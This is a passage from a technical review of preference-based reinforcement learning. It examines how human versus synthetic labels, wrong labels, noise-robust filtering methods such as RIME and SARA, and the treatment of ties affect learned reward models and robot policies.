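They argue that people don't weigh every moment of a clip equally. Early events affect how people see the rest, and a few events, such as a fall, dominate the judgement. A reward model that scores each moment separately cannot represent such labels well, though it can represent synthetic labels, which are sums of scores for each moment. If this is right, some of the apparent noise in human labels comes from the model that researchers fit to them.

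The evidence is mixed. In part of their study, Yuan and colleagues used IQL, the same learning algorithm as Kim's team. There, the Preference Transformer did slightly worse than the simple network with crowd labels for walking, hopping and running. The averages also hide large differences between human and synthetic labels, in both directions. On one set of recordings from the large maze, the Preference Transformer scored 42 with human labels and 23 with synthetic ones. On another set from the same maze, it scored 20 with human labels and 45 with synthetic ones.

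*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines human labels from Kim's team for walking and hopping with new labels for robot-arm tasks from four people with no robotics background. Over seven datasets, policies averaged 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with synthetic ones. Most of the difference came from one set of Walker recordings, where policies scored 91 with human labels and 108 with synthetic ones. Kim and colleagues had scored 110 on that dataset with both kinds of label, so the human labels contained enough information to train a good policy.

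The gap can also favour human labels. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), the Preference Transformer combined with CQL did much worse with synthetic labels than with human ones. The researchers concluded, as Kim's team had, that the two kinds of label have different characteristics and are not interchangeable.

### When is a mismatch not a mistake?

Raters in these studies had a few lines of instructions and a video, and never learned the programmed reward. A rater's label may differ from the synthetic one through error, such as pressing the wrong key or misreading a clip. It can also differ without any error by the rater, because the instructions and the reward define the task differently, because the reward includes something that viewers can't see, or because the reward poorly describes what people want.

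In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a small drone to fly repeated vertical loops. The person who labelled the clips had also written the programmed reward, so they certainly understood the task. This rater saw 1,064 pairs of clips, could not judge 64 and called 76 ties. On the other 924 pairs, the rater agreed with their own reward function only 561 times (60.7%), when guessing would give about 50%.

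Despite this, the policy trained on these labels flew the loops in simulation and on a real drone. The team then used human labels alone to teach the drone a vertical figure of eight, for which they had written no reward.

Merk and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the reward function, which adds up terms for the drone's speed around a target circle, its distance from the plane of the loop and the jerkiness of its commands. People judge the manoeuvre as a whole, including its timing and how smooth it looks, and those qualities are hard to score moment by moment. The rater also had less information than the reward function, because a video doesn't show the commands and the apparent shape of a loop depends on the camera angle.

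That explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because some of the 363 disagreements may have come from the rater answering inconsistently. The researchers could have checked this by showing the rater some pairs a second time. Disagreements that the rater repeated would reflect a real difference between the person's standard and the reward, and the rest would be noise.

Some evidence suggests that people label inconsistently, but it comes from scoring, which people seem to do less consistently than comparing. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people scored agents live in three games and often gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different moments. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated simulated robots and often gave different ratings to behaviour that earned similar programmed rewards. Policies trained on their ratings were still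 only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ratings.

Some studies make it harder to tell what people would have chosen for themselves. Cao and colleagues asked five volunteers to compare clips of a robot arm opening a window, and showed each clip's total programmed reward above it. The researchers meant these totals only as a rough guide, since people don't judge by reward alone. But displayed numbers strongly shifted people's labels in the delivery experiments, so high agreement with the programmed reward would be weak evidence of the volunteers' own judgement.

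Some goals have no single correct label. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), 21 people watched agents farming apples and judged whether the agents behaved respectfully. Their agreement over 50 clips, measured by kappa, was 0.336, which the researchers take as a sign that values are personal. Taking the majority vote would count the minority's answers as errors, even if those people applied their own idea of respect consistently.

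Repeated pairs would help here too, because someone who disagrees with others but gives the same answer twice is unlikely to be guessing. This check isn't possible with the largest of these datasets, because Metcalf and colleagues let each person judge a pair only once.

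## How much do wrong labels damage what is learned?

A rater may press the wrong key, miss the difference between two similar clips or misunderstand the task. All three mistakes produce wrong labels, but collecting more labels undoes only some of the damage.

### Which errors average out?

*Random slips* can happen on any pair. Suppose a rater slips on a share $\varepsilon$ of pairs and gives the opposite of the intended answer. If the rater would otherwise pick the better clip with probability $P$, the probability becomes

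$$(1-2\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon$$

As long as slips affect fewer than half the pairs, the better clip still gets most of the votes, so a reward model with enough labels can rank the clips correctly. But the majority is smaller and takes more labels to detect. For close comparisons, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$:

| Share of labels that are wrong | Labels needed to match 100 labels without slips |
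|---|---|
| 10% | 156 |
| 20% | 278 |
| 30% | 625 |
| 40% | 2,500 |

Raters make more errors when two clips are more similar. The Bradley-Terry formula accounts for this, because its predicted chance that a rater prefers one clip to the other approaches 50% when the two are nearly equal. These errors usually do little harm, since putting either clip first hardly changes the reward. But clips can look alike and still differ in something important. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) gives the example of a football that is barely visible on the screen. Raters who don't notice the ball can only guess, and a reward model trained on their guesses learns that the ball's position doesn't matter.

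*Systematic bias* pushes answers in one direction, so collecting more labels reinforces the mistake. If a misunderstanding leads raters to pick the worse clip 70% of the time, the majority of 11 labels will be wrong 92% of the time, and the majority of 101 labels more than 99.9% of the time.

### How does the 2017 correction work?

Christiano and colleagues did not try to find the wrong labels. Their assumption that 10% of answers are random changes the predicted probability $P$ to

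$$P' = 0.9P + 0.05$$

Random answers are right half the time, so this formula allows for 5% of labels being wrong. Allowing for 10% would require $0.8P + 0.1$.

Suppose the reward model puts clip 1 ahead by 6 points and the rater picks clip 2. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.0025, so the loss is −ln 0.0025, or 6.0. With the correction, the probability is 0.9 × 0.0025 + 0.05 = 0.052 and the loss is 2.95. The correction has an even larger effect on how strongly the label pulls the two totals back together:

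| Difference in predicted reward | Loss from a wrong label | With correction | Pull from a wrong label | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 2.38 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 2.95 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

At a difference of 6, the label has almost no effect on the reward model. This is useful if the rater made a mistake, but harmful if the rater was right and the model was wrong.

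Lee and colleagues later tested this idea with a different formula. They applied the 0.9 and 0.05 to the labels instead of the predictions, so a clear choice counted as 95% for one clip and 5% for the other. In the example above, this method, called *label smoothing*, leaves the loss at 5.7 and the pull at 0.95, so the wrong label still has nearly its full effect. They found only marginal gains on the Walker when 10% of labels were wrong. Although they present label smoothing as the same technique as the 2017 correction, their result is weak evidence about how well that correction works.

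### The simulated raters in B-Pref

Lee and colleagues built the B-Pref benchmark to test learning algorithms against imperfect raters without paying people. A program calculates the programmed reward of both clips and then goes through four steps:

1. *Skip.* If neither clip earns enough reward, it discards the pair.
2. *Tie.* If the clips' rewards are close enough, it gives half a vote to each.
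3. *Choose.* Otherwise, it picks clip 1 with the probability below.
4. *Slip.* It reverses the choice with probability $\varepsilon$.

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(G_1-G_2)}}, \qquad G = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t$$

Here $H$ is the number of time steps in a clip and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The setting $\beta$ controls how reliably the program picks the better clip, and $\gamma$ controls how much it discounts the early part. A perfect rater has an infinite $\beta$, a $\gamma$ of 1, no slips and no thresholds. Each of the five imperfect raters changes one of these settings:

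- The *stochastic* rater has a $\beta$ of 1. That is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, so it picks the better clip 95% of the time when that clip is ahead by 3 points.
- The *mistaken* rater has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, so it reverses 10% of its answers, including the easy ones.
- The *short-sighted* rater has a $\gamma$ of 0.9. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps get 65% of the weight and the first 25 get only 7%.
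- The *skipping* rater discards a pair if both clips earn less than 10% of what the current policy earns in an average clip.
- The *equal* rater calls a tie if the difference between the clips is below that same threshold.

For example, if the policy earns 30 points in an average clip, the threshold is 3 points. Because the threshold depends on the policy's average, it rises as the policy improves, and the same rule works on tasks with different reward scales. Lee and colleagues did not adjust $\beta$ for reward scale. The stochastic rater therefore makes many more mistakes on tasks with small rewards than on tasks with large ones, which makes its results hard to compare between tasks.

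### How much damage do the simulated raters do?

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method. Both often performed poorly with the mistaken and stochastic raters. The benchmark presents these results as graphs, but Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, later ran most of the same tests with PEBBLE and published the numbers. The Walker and Quadruped can earn up to 1,000 points, and the two robot-arm tasks show how often the arm succeeded:

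| Simulated rater | Walker | Quadruped | Button press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Equal | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skipping | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 | 100% | 48% |
| Mistaken (10% reversed) | 749 | 292 | 93% | 37% |

Reversing 10% of the labels more than halved the Quadruped's return but made little difference to the button task. The Hammer results varied so much between runs that the differences in that column mean little. Ties and skipped pairs seem to have helped on the Quadruped, as Lee and colleagues also found. For their fourth task, sweeping a ball into a hole, Cheng and colleagues report only an average success rate of 19% over five error rates up to 30%.

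The information lost to random slips does not fully explain this damage. By the formula for close comparisons, 20,000 button labels with 20% wrong should carry as much information as 7,200 correct ones, and 10,000 labels with 10% wrong as much as 6,400. Yet the larger set led to success in 26% of attempts and the smaller set in 93%.

One likely reason is that a neural network can memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging them out. Another is that the policy learns from the faulty reward and then produces the clips for the next round of labelling, so early mistakes affect what raters see later.

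Small errors in the reward can also add up over time. Cheng and colleagues show that if the learned reward is off by an average of $\delta$ at each moment, the agent's estimate of its long-run total can be off by as much as

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma_{\text{agent}}}$$

where $\gamma_{\text{agent}}$ is the agent's own discount for future rewards. At PEBBLE's setting of 0.99, the total could be off by 100 times the average error. This is an upper limit, and errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

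### What did human mistakes do in Atari?

Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates of 5% to 10% among their contractors. To test the effect of such mistakes, they added errors at several rates to synthetic labels for all nine games. Errors at the contractors' rate had a minor effect in most games but did significant damage in Montezuma's Revenge.

Points are rare in that game, so in most pairs neither clip earns any and the synthetic labeller labels the pair a tie. The reward model has to learn the goal from the few remaining labels, which is probably why mistakes among them do so much harm.

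Random mistakes therefore explain only part of why human labels did worse than synthetic ones in three games. The raters' preference for hitting the ball over scoring in Pong and Breakout explains another part. They may have given those labels intentionally, and more labels from the same people would have repeated the bias.

In Q\*bert, by contrast, errors on close comparisons did little damage. The reward model trained on human labels missed small differences over short stretches, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but the total reward it predicted over 1,000 steps matched the game's score well.

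Any of several differences could explain why mistakes did so little harm in most Atari games when 10% wrong labels hurt the Quadruped so badly. Ibarz and colleagues used the 2017 correction and several other safeguards against memorising labels, such as adding random noise to the images and randomly switching off parts of the network during training. Their agents also started from expert demonstrations, so they depended less on the labels. The tasks themselves were different too.

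### How does RIME find wrong labels?

RIME is a version of PEBBLE that tries to identify wrong labels and remove or reverse them. It relies on the observation that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. Early in training, a label that strongly contradicts the reward model is therefore more likely than others to be wrong.

Each time the reward model trains, RIME checks every label collected so far:

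1. It calculates how strongly the label contradicts the model's prediction. For a clear choice between two clips, this is the same as the loss.
2. If the loss is below a lower threshold, it keeps the label.
3. If the loss is above an upper threshold of 6.9, it reverses the label. At that point, the model gives the rater's answer a chance of less than 1 in 1,000.
4. It leaves out everything in between for this round, but may bring those labels back later.

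The lower threshold comes from a short argument. Suppose that correct labels never have a loss above $\rho$. The model must then give every correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, which leaves at most $1-e^{-\rho}$ for the wrong answer. A wrong label must therefore have a loss of at least

$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, for example, wrong labels have a loss of at least 0.93. RIME estimates $\rho$ from the largest loss among the labels it used last time. It also adds a margin, because correct labels for new kinds of behaviour may have high losses at first. The margin depends on how much the losses vary, and it shrinks during training.

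This filter needs a reasonable reward model from the start. In PEBBLE, the agent first explores for novelty without any labels. RIME uses this period to train the reward model to predict novelty, so the model doesn't start from random scores. Cheng and colleagues call this a *warm start*.

### How well does RIME work?

Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE on the same number of labels, reversing 10%, 20% or 30% of them at random. Each cell gives PEBBLE's result and then RIME's:

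| Task | Labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 749 / 909 | 490 / 806 | 230 / 493 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | 292 / 484 | 171 / 400 | 125 / 117 |
| Button press | 10,000 | 93% / 100% | 22% / 92% | 18% / 39% |
| Hammer | 20,000 | 37% / 47% | 20% / 41% | 16% / 2% |

With 20% of labels wrong, RIME did about as well as PEBBLE with 10% wrong, or better, on all four tasks. At 30%, it fell behind PEBBLE on the Hammer and did no better on the Quadruped. Doubling the number of labels, with 30% still wrong, raised RIME's results to 741 on the Walker (431 for PEBBLE), 301 on the Quadruped (165 for PEBBLE) and 80% on the button task (22% for PEBBLE).

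The warm start accounted for much of the gain on the Walker. With 1,000 labels, 30% of them wrong, RIME scored only 457 without the warm start. The filter was more important on the button task, where RIME without the warm start still succeeded 65% of the time.

A simpler filter, which drops the labels with the largest losses, up to 30% of all labels, reached 572 on the Walker and 74% on the button task. That limit happened to match the true error rate, which nobody would know in a real project.

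Cheng and colleagues judged that even RIME failed when 40% of the labels were wrong on the Cheetah and 45% on the Walker. They still judged that it failed with ten times as many labels, although the extra labels raised the Walker's score from 164 to 313.

RIME also risks circularity, because it uses the reward model's own predictions to filter the labels that train it. With 30% wrong labels, its lower threshold settled at 0.97 on the Walker and 0.71 on the button task, which means it kept a label only if the model gave the rater's answer a probability of at least 38% and 49%, respectively. So on the button task, the model was training almost entirely on labels that already matched its predictions, plus those RIME had reversed. This works if the model has learned the right pattern, but if it hasn't, RIME tends to discard or reverse the labels that could correct it.

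### What if the errors fall on similar clips?

RIME flags labels with a large loss, so it can miss a wrong label on a close pair, where the loss is small. With a loss threshold of 0.97, it keeps a wrong label whenever the reward model's total predicted rewards for the two clips differ by less than about 0.5.

Li and colleagues tested how much this matters. They reversed the same share of labels each time but changed which pairs were affected. These are RIME's returns with 30% of labels wrong:

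| Which labels are wrong | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs of similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs that the reward model scores as close | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| A mixture of both | 369 | 295 | 156 |

On the Walker, errors on close pairs did less damage than random errors, as one would expect if such errors reduce reward only slightly. On the other two robots they did more damage, perhaps because RIME kept more of the wrong labels. At an error rate of 10%, eight kinds of patterned error led to lower returns than random errors in 83% of comparisons across the three robots, though many of the individual differences are within the normal variation between runs.

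The test that targets close scores is also harsher than human confusion. It reverses the label on every pair whose scores differ by less than a cutoff, while a person who can't tell two clips apart would guess correctly about half the time. For guessing alone to make 30% of labels wrong, the person would have to guess on 60% of the pairs.

Li and colleagues compared RIME under these conditions with PEBBLE and two other methods that don't filter labels. RIME did not come first in 94% of cases on the Cheetah, 63% on the Walker and 56% on the Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time, so only the Cheetah result is clearly bad for RIME.

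Li and colleagues also collected labels from language models that can read images. The smallest model mislabelled 46% of pairs in a pole-balancing task, yet the agent learned the task. When the researchers reversed nearly the same share of labels at random, the agent failed completely. Most of the model's mistakes, unlike the random ones, were on pairs of images in which the pole leaned at almost the same angle, so the reward model could still learn to tell good balance from bad.

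### Are there better methods for human labels?

Among the newer methods, SARA has the best evidence on human labels. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, abandon the comparison between the two clips in a pair. Their method works as follows:

1. It puts every winning clip in one group and every losing clip in another. Clips from tied pairs go in both.
2. It trains a network to summarise a group of clips as a list of numbers. Summaries of different random samples of winners should be similar to each other and different from summaries of losers.
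3. It summarises all the winners together and keeps the result fixed.
4. It rewards the agent according to how closely its behaviour so far resembles that summary.

A few wrong labels put some poor clips among the winners but have little effect on the summary of the whole group. The drawback is that SARA ignores which clip beat which, so it counts a mediocre clip as a winner if it beat a terrible one, and a good clip as a loser if it lost to an excellent one.

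Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA on recorded robot behaviour with human labels, and reversed a further 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of those labels. SARA's results stayed stable with up to 20% reversed, while some competing methods lost up to 73% of their return on some datasets. At 40%, every method got worse, though SARA generally stayed competitive. Its advantage over each competitor was statistically significant across 24 combinations of task and error rate, but many of those combinations share recordings and human labels, so they are not independent tests.

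The human labels make this test more realistic than most, but the added errors were still random. The test also measures success by the programmed reward, so it can't show whether SARA would overcome a bias that the raters share.

*TREND* (2025) trains three reward models together, each selecting labels that seem reliable to train the others, and uses a few expert demonstrations to help. The method still worked when up to 40% of the labels, which came from a language model, were wrong, and it raised the success rate on a drawer-opening task by more than 40%. Because it needs demonstrations, it can't be used for tasks that nobody can demonstrate.

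### Do simulated errors resemble real ones?

Researchers still use B-Pref's simulated raters. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tests its method with and without B-Pref errors, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the same errors to raters who label one clip at a time. But there are good reasons to doubt that simulated raters make the same mistakes as people.

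The best evidence comes from a small test by Cheng and colleagues. Five students with no knowledge of robotics each compared 100 pairs of clips, knowing only that the robot should learn to do backflips. They labelled pairs for two methods, RIME and PEBBLE, in a shuffled order, so they could not favour either one. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a reward function written by experts, but RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

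If those errors had been random, 100 labels would have been worth about four correct ones, and a robot is unlikely to learn a backflip from four comparisons. The students' disagreements with the experts' reward must have followed some pattern. The students may have disagreed mostly on close pairs, or they may have had a reasonable idea of a good backflip that differed from the experts' formula. The drone pilot's labels in the previous section contradicted the programmed reward about as often and also produced a good policy.

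*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* treats such disagreement as noise. It reports that when random errors were added to synthetic labels for a four-legged robot, every method got worse as the error rate approached 50%. It attributes its limited results on the pen-turning tasks to the quality of the human labels, which contradicted the programmed reward on up to 60% of pairs. But random error is a poor description of labels like these, because if 60% were wrong at random, reversing them all would make 60% right.

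Rates of disagreement between raters can also mislead about how often they are wrong. Rajaram and colleagues support their choice of error rates with a 25% disagreement rate from work on language models. If two raters make independent mistakes at the same rate $e$, they disagree on a share $2e(1-e)$ of pairs, so 25% disagreement implies that each is wrong about 15% of the time. If they share a misunderstanding, their error rate could be much higher.

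B-Pref largely leaves out shared misunderstandings because all its raters work from the programmed reward. Simulating a large crowd doesn't solve this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) created 100 simulated raters with different amounts of randomness, short-sightedness and slips, but all 100 judged by the same reward. Real raters may disagree about whether a fast stumble is better than a slow walk, and this simulation doesn't represent that.

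### Is it better to prevent errors or correct them?

None of these studies compares training raters with filtering their labels on the same task. Still, the results suggest what each can do.

Filtering is an attractive way to handle random slips. RIME's results at 20% wrong labels suggest that the filter helps at least as much as halving the number of slips would. At that rate it requires no extra work from raters, although someone has to tune several settings. At higher rates it needs more labels, and near 40% even a large number of extra labels may not help.

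Training raters can also add only a few minutes of practice to hours of labelling. If raters on other tasks could reach the 98% agreement with experts seen in the left-turn experiment, a noise-robust algorithm would have few wrong labels left to correct.

Filtering can make matters worse when wrong labels come from a misunderstanding. In the Q\*bert example, two of the three raters don't know about the floating discs. Once the reward model has learned from their labels to give every escape a lower score, the third rater's correct labels contradict the model, so RIME would leave them out or reverse them. One sentence about the discs in the instructions would prevent the error.

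## What should a rater answer when two clips look equal or cannot be judged?

A rater can only get a pair wrong if it has a right answer. In some pairs neither clip is better, and in others the rater can't make out which one is. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a button for each case:

- *Tie*, if both clips looked about the same.
- *Can't tell*, if the rater didn't understand what was going on in a clip or found it hard to evaluate.

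The Atari instructions, unlike the robot ones, also include a request to keep "can't tell" answers to a minimum unless the rater is truly confused. No reason is given, but each such answer takes several seconds of paid time and produces no label.

The instructions for the pendulum task told raters to expect many ties, because the pendulum would have fallen in both clips, and many "can't tells", because it would be off the side of the screen. If only one clip showed the pendulum, and it hadn't fallen, raters were to choose that clip. Without this rule, they might have answered "can't tell" whenever a pendulum was out of sight. The reward model would then have learned almost nothing about how to score leaving the screen, and the policy could have come to move the pendulum out of view without a penalty.

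The tie rule is less clear about clips that look different but are equally good. For example, the agent in BeamRider might shoot a ship on the left in one clip and a ship on the right in the other. Most raters would presumably call this a tie, which is the correct label for training the reward model, because training treats tied clips as equally good whether or not they look alike.

### What does each answer do to the reward model?

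A tie gives half a vote to each clip, so its loss is

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln P(1 \succ 2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln P(2 \succ 1)$$

Suppose the reward model puts clip 1 ahead by 2 points, which means it predicts an 88% chance that the rater prefers clip 1. The possible answers then have these effects:

| Answer | Loss | Effect on the predicted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | 1.13 | Shrinks it, with a strength of 0.38 |
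| Can't tell | None | None |
| Guess that happens to favour clip 1 | 0.13 | Widens it, with a strength of 0.12 |
| Guess that happens to favour clip 2 | 2.13 | Shrinks it, with a strength of 0.88 |

A tie label trains the model to bring the two clips' total predicted rewards closer together. When the totals are equal, the loss is at its minimum of 0.69 and the label no longer changes them.

If a rater who sees no difference has to choose and does so at random, the two possible guesses have an average loss of 1.13 and an average pull of 0.38. Over many labels, random guesses therefore have the same average effect on the model as ties. But each guess pushes the model too far in one direction or the other, and the model may memorise individual guesses before they average out.

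Too many ties cause a different problem. A reward model that gives every moment the same score fits every tie perfectly, so only the other labels rule out such a model. Christiano and colleagues noted that ties are still quite informative as long as they are not too common. In their Atari experiments, ties from the synthetic labeller never made up a large majority of the data.

Half votes also hide the difference between indifference and disagreement. The average label is half a vote for each clip whether ten raters all call the pair a tie or five strongly prefer one clip and five strongly prefer the other. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which discusses ratings of text, argues that ties are not noise and that shared indifference should be kept separate from disagreement. If the raters are indifferent, a robot can learn either behaviour, but if they disagree, half of them will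 dislike whichever one it learns.

### What goes missing when hard pairs are dropped?

Raters drop the close pairs, so the remaining pairs make choosing between clips look easier than it is. Dropping pairs at random would only make the dataset smaller.

The best evidence for this pattern comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties were more common when the chatbots were more evenly matched (a correlation of −0.58 between the tie rate and the winning margin). Among nearly even matches, the median tie rate was 21%. In close contests, the margins looked larger when ties were left out than when they were counted as half votes.

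Dropping close pairs also removes evidence that some differences don't matter. For example, raters comparing walking robots might skip every pair in which both robots walk equally well, even when one swings its arms more. If arm-swinging happens to be more common among the winners of the remaining pairs, the reward model may learn to reward it. The skipped pairs would have corrected this, because raters had no preference in them despite the difference in arm-swinging.

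Unlike a tie, a "can't tell" answer is not evidence that the clips are equal. If a rater can't see how far a drawer has opened, storing the answer as a tie teaches the model that opening it further is no better. Bakshi and Bose stored their undecided drawer pairs this way, but deleting them would not have supplied the missing information either. Someone had to find out which clip was better, for example by using another camera angle.

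### Do researchers mean the same thing by these answers?

The four answers from 2017 have become a standard list, but their meanings have shifted. One of the simulated raters that Lee and colleagues built skips pairs in which both clips are poor. Such a skip does not signal confusion, because a rater can see that both robots have fallen over. Under the 2017 Hopper rules, a rater would still rank such a pair, since staying put beats moving left. When Lee and colleagues discuss why skips, like ties, helped on the Quadruped, they give skips a third meaning by describing the skipped pairs as ones with similar behaviour.

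In *CLARIFY*, the simulated rater skips a pair when the two clips earn nearly the same reward, however good or bad they are. Lee and colleagues would record the same pair as a tie. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a method for training robot arms, lists half a vote for each clip as the label for "incomparable". *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025), a method for training four-legged robots, uses the value 0.5 both for behaviours that are equally good and for ones that are hard to rank, but leaves these pairs out when training the reward model.

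| Study | Answer | When it applies | Use in training the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Tie | Clips look about the same | Half a vote each |
| Christiano and colleagues | Can't tell | Rater is confused | None |
| Lee and colleagues | Equal | Clips earn similar rewards | Half a vote each |
| Lee and colleagues | Skip | Both clips are poor | None |
| *CLARIFY* | No comparison | Clips are too similar | None |
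| Ni and colleagues | Incomparable | Rater can't compare the clips | Half a vote each |
| Kadokawa and colleagues | Can't decide | Equally good or hard to rank | None |

A rater who moved between these projects could give the same answer for the same reason and have a different effect on the robot. Merging the datasets would mix real ties with pairs that nobody could judge.

The same blurring occurs outside robotics. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), people comparing text answers could choose "Tie" if both were equally good, or "Both bad / cannot judge". The second option combines pairs in which the rater judged both answers wrong with items that nobody could judge reliably.

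Researchers can also narrow the definition of a tie. In *TrustRoboReward* (2026), an AI model compares pairs of robot videos and may call a tie only if both videos "genuinely show the same level of task completion". This rule is meant to keep ties informative by stopping the model from calling every difficult pair a tie. The same wording could work for people, provided they also have a "can't tell" button for pairs that are too hard to judge.

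### Can a model expect ties?

The Bradley-Terry formula gives probabilities for only two outcomes. Ties can be included by counting each as half a vote for each clip, but the formula still gives no probability that a rater will call a tie. Two older extensions of the formula add that probability.

Rao and Kupper proposed theirs in 1967. They reasoned that a judge whose senses aren't sharp enough to detect a small difference will declare a tie. Their model adds a threshold, which a setting $\theta$ controls. With $R_1$ and $R_2$ as the total rewards of the two clips,

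$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + \theta e^{R_2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2 - 1)\,e^{R_1}e^{R_2}}{(e^{R_1} + \theta e^{R_2})(e^{R_2} + \theta e^{R_1})}$$

Davidson's model of 1970 starts from a different requirement: the odds of clip 1 winning rather than clip 2 should be the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, whether or not ties are possible. With a setting $\nu$ for how common ties are,

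$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2} + 2\nu\, e^{(R_1+R_2)/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\, e^{(R_1+R_2)/2}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2} + 2\nu\, e^{(R_1+R_2)/2}}$$

Both models reduce to Bradley-Terry when ties are impossible ($\theta = 1$ or $\nu = 0$). Some texts, including *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010), write $\nu$ where this formula has $2\nu$, so a value of $\nu$ copied from one paper to another can be off by a factor of two.

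As *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains, Davidson's model splits the judgement into two steps, first whether the rater has a preference and then which clip they prefer. The second step follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. The Rao-Kupper model can't be split this way because its threshold affects both steps.

This has a practical consequence for dropped ties. Take two clips whose true difference is 1, and set $\theta = 3$ and $\nu = 1$, so that raters call a tie on half of all exactly equal pairs:

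| | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Better clip wins | 47.5% | 38.7% |
| Tie | 41.5% | 47.0% |
| Worse clip wins | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Difference that Bradley-Terry infers if ties are dropped | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Difference that Bradley-Terry infers if ties are half votes | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Whether to drop ties depends on why raters call them. If raters behave as Rao and Kupper assumed, dropping ties exaggerates the difference between the clips by almost half. If they behave as Davidson assumed, dropping ties does no harm beyond shrinking the dataset, but counting each tie as half a vote for each clip distorts the result.

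The two models differ most on pairs that should be easy. At a true difference of 4, the Rao-Kupper model predicts ties on 5% of pairs and Davidson's on 21%. A pilot in which several people label the same pairs could show which model better matches raters' answers. It could also be used to set each model's tie parameter. If raters call ties on 60% of equally good pairs, $\theta$ is 4 and $\nu$ is 1.5.

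Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out how much forced guesses distort a reward model when people follow the Rao-Kupper rule. If the true difference is $\Delta$ and raters guess at random on ties, the model learns

$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \ln\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)\,e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2 + 2\theta\, e^{-\Delta}}$$

The learned difference is always smaller than the true one but has the same sign, so the clips stay in the right order. The difference shrinks by at most $\ln\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, which is 0.51 when $\theta$ is 3. At that setting, very small differences shrink by a quarter and large ones by a smaller fraction, so a policy trained on such a reward would slightly undervalue small improvements compared with large ones.

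### Do models that expect ties learn better?

The tests so far have used text. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried both extensions on translation and summarisation in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model but relies on the same Bradley-Terry formula.

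For each sentence to be translated, they generated 32 translations and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Then they compared four ways of training:

1. Ordinary DPO on the clear pairs only.
2. Ordinary DPO on all pairs, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner of each tied pair.
3. DPO with the Rao-Kupper model on all pairs.
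4. DPO with Davidson's model on all pairs.

The second method, which amounts to a forced choice, gave worse translations than the first. The third and fourth methods did about as well as the first and changed the original language model less. The results for summarisation were similar. Including ties therefore didn't lower quality when the method allowed for them, but it didn't raise the best quality either.

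Training on tied pairs did make the models better at recognising ties. Chen and colleagues tested whether the trained models could tell clear pairs from tied ones on new translations. Under the Rao-Kupper rule, the model trained only on clear pairs recognised 87% of the clear pairs but 33% of the ties. Training with the Rao-Kupper model on all pairs changed these figures to 75% and 72%. The model trained only on clear pairs often gave one translation in a tied pair a probability close to 100% of being better. A robot's reward model could make the same mistake if raters' ties were left out of its training data, and training would then optimise the policy for differences that nobody cares about.

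Liu and colleagues also found, in a simulation with known rewards, that a reward model using the Rao-Kupper formula came closer to the true differences than one using Bradley-Terry, though the average improvement was only 0.02 to 0.04. They then corrected for the shrinkage in a large set of chatbot comparisons that had no tie option, and a small language model's accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 53% to 60%. This was the best result from the several values of $\theta$ they tried.

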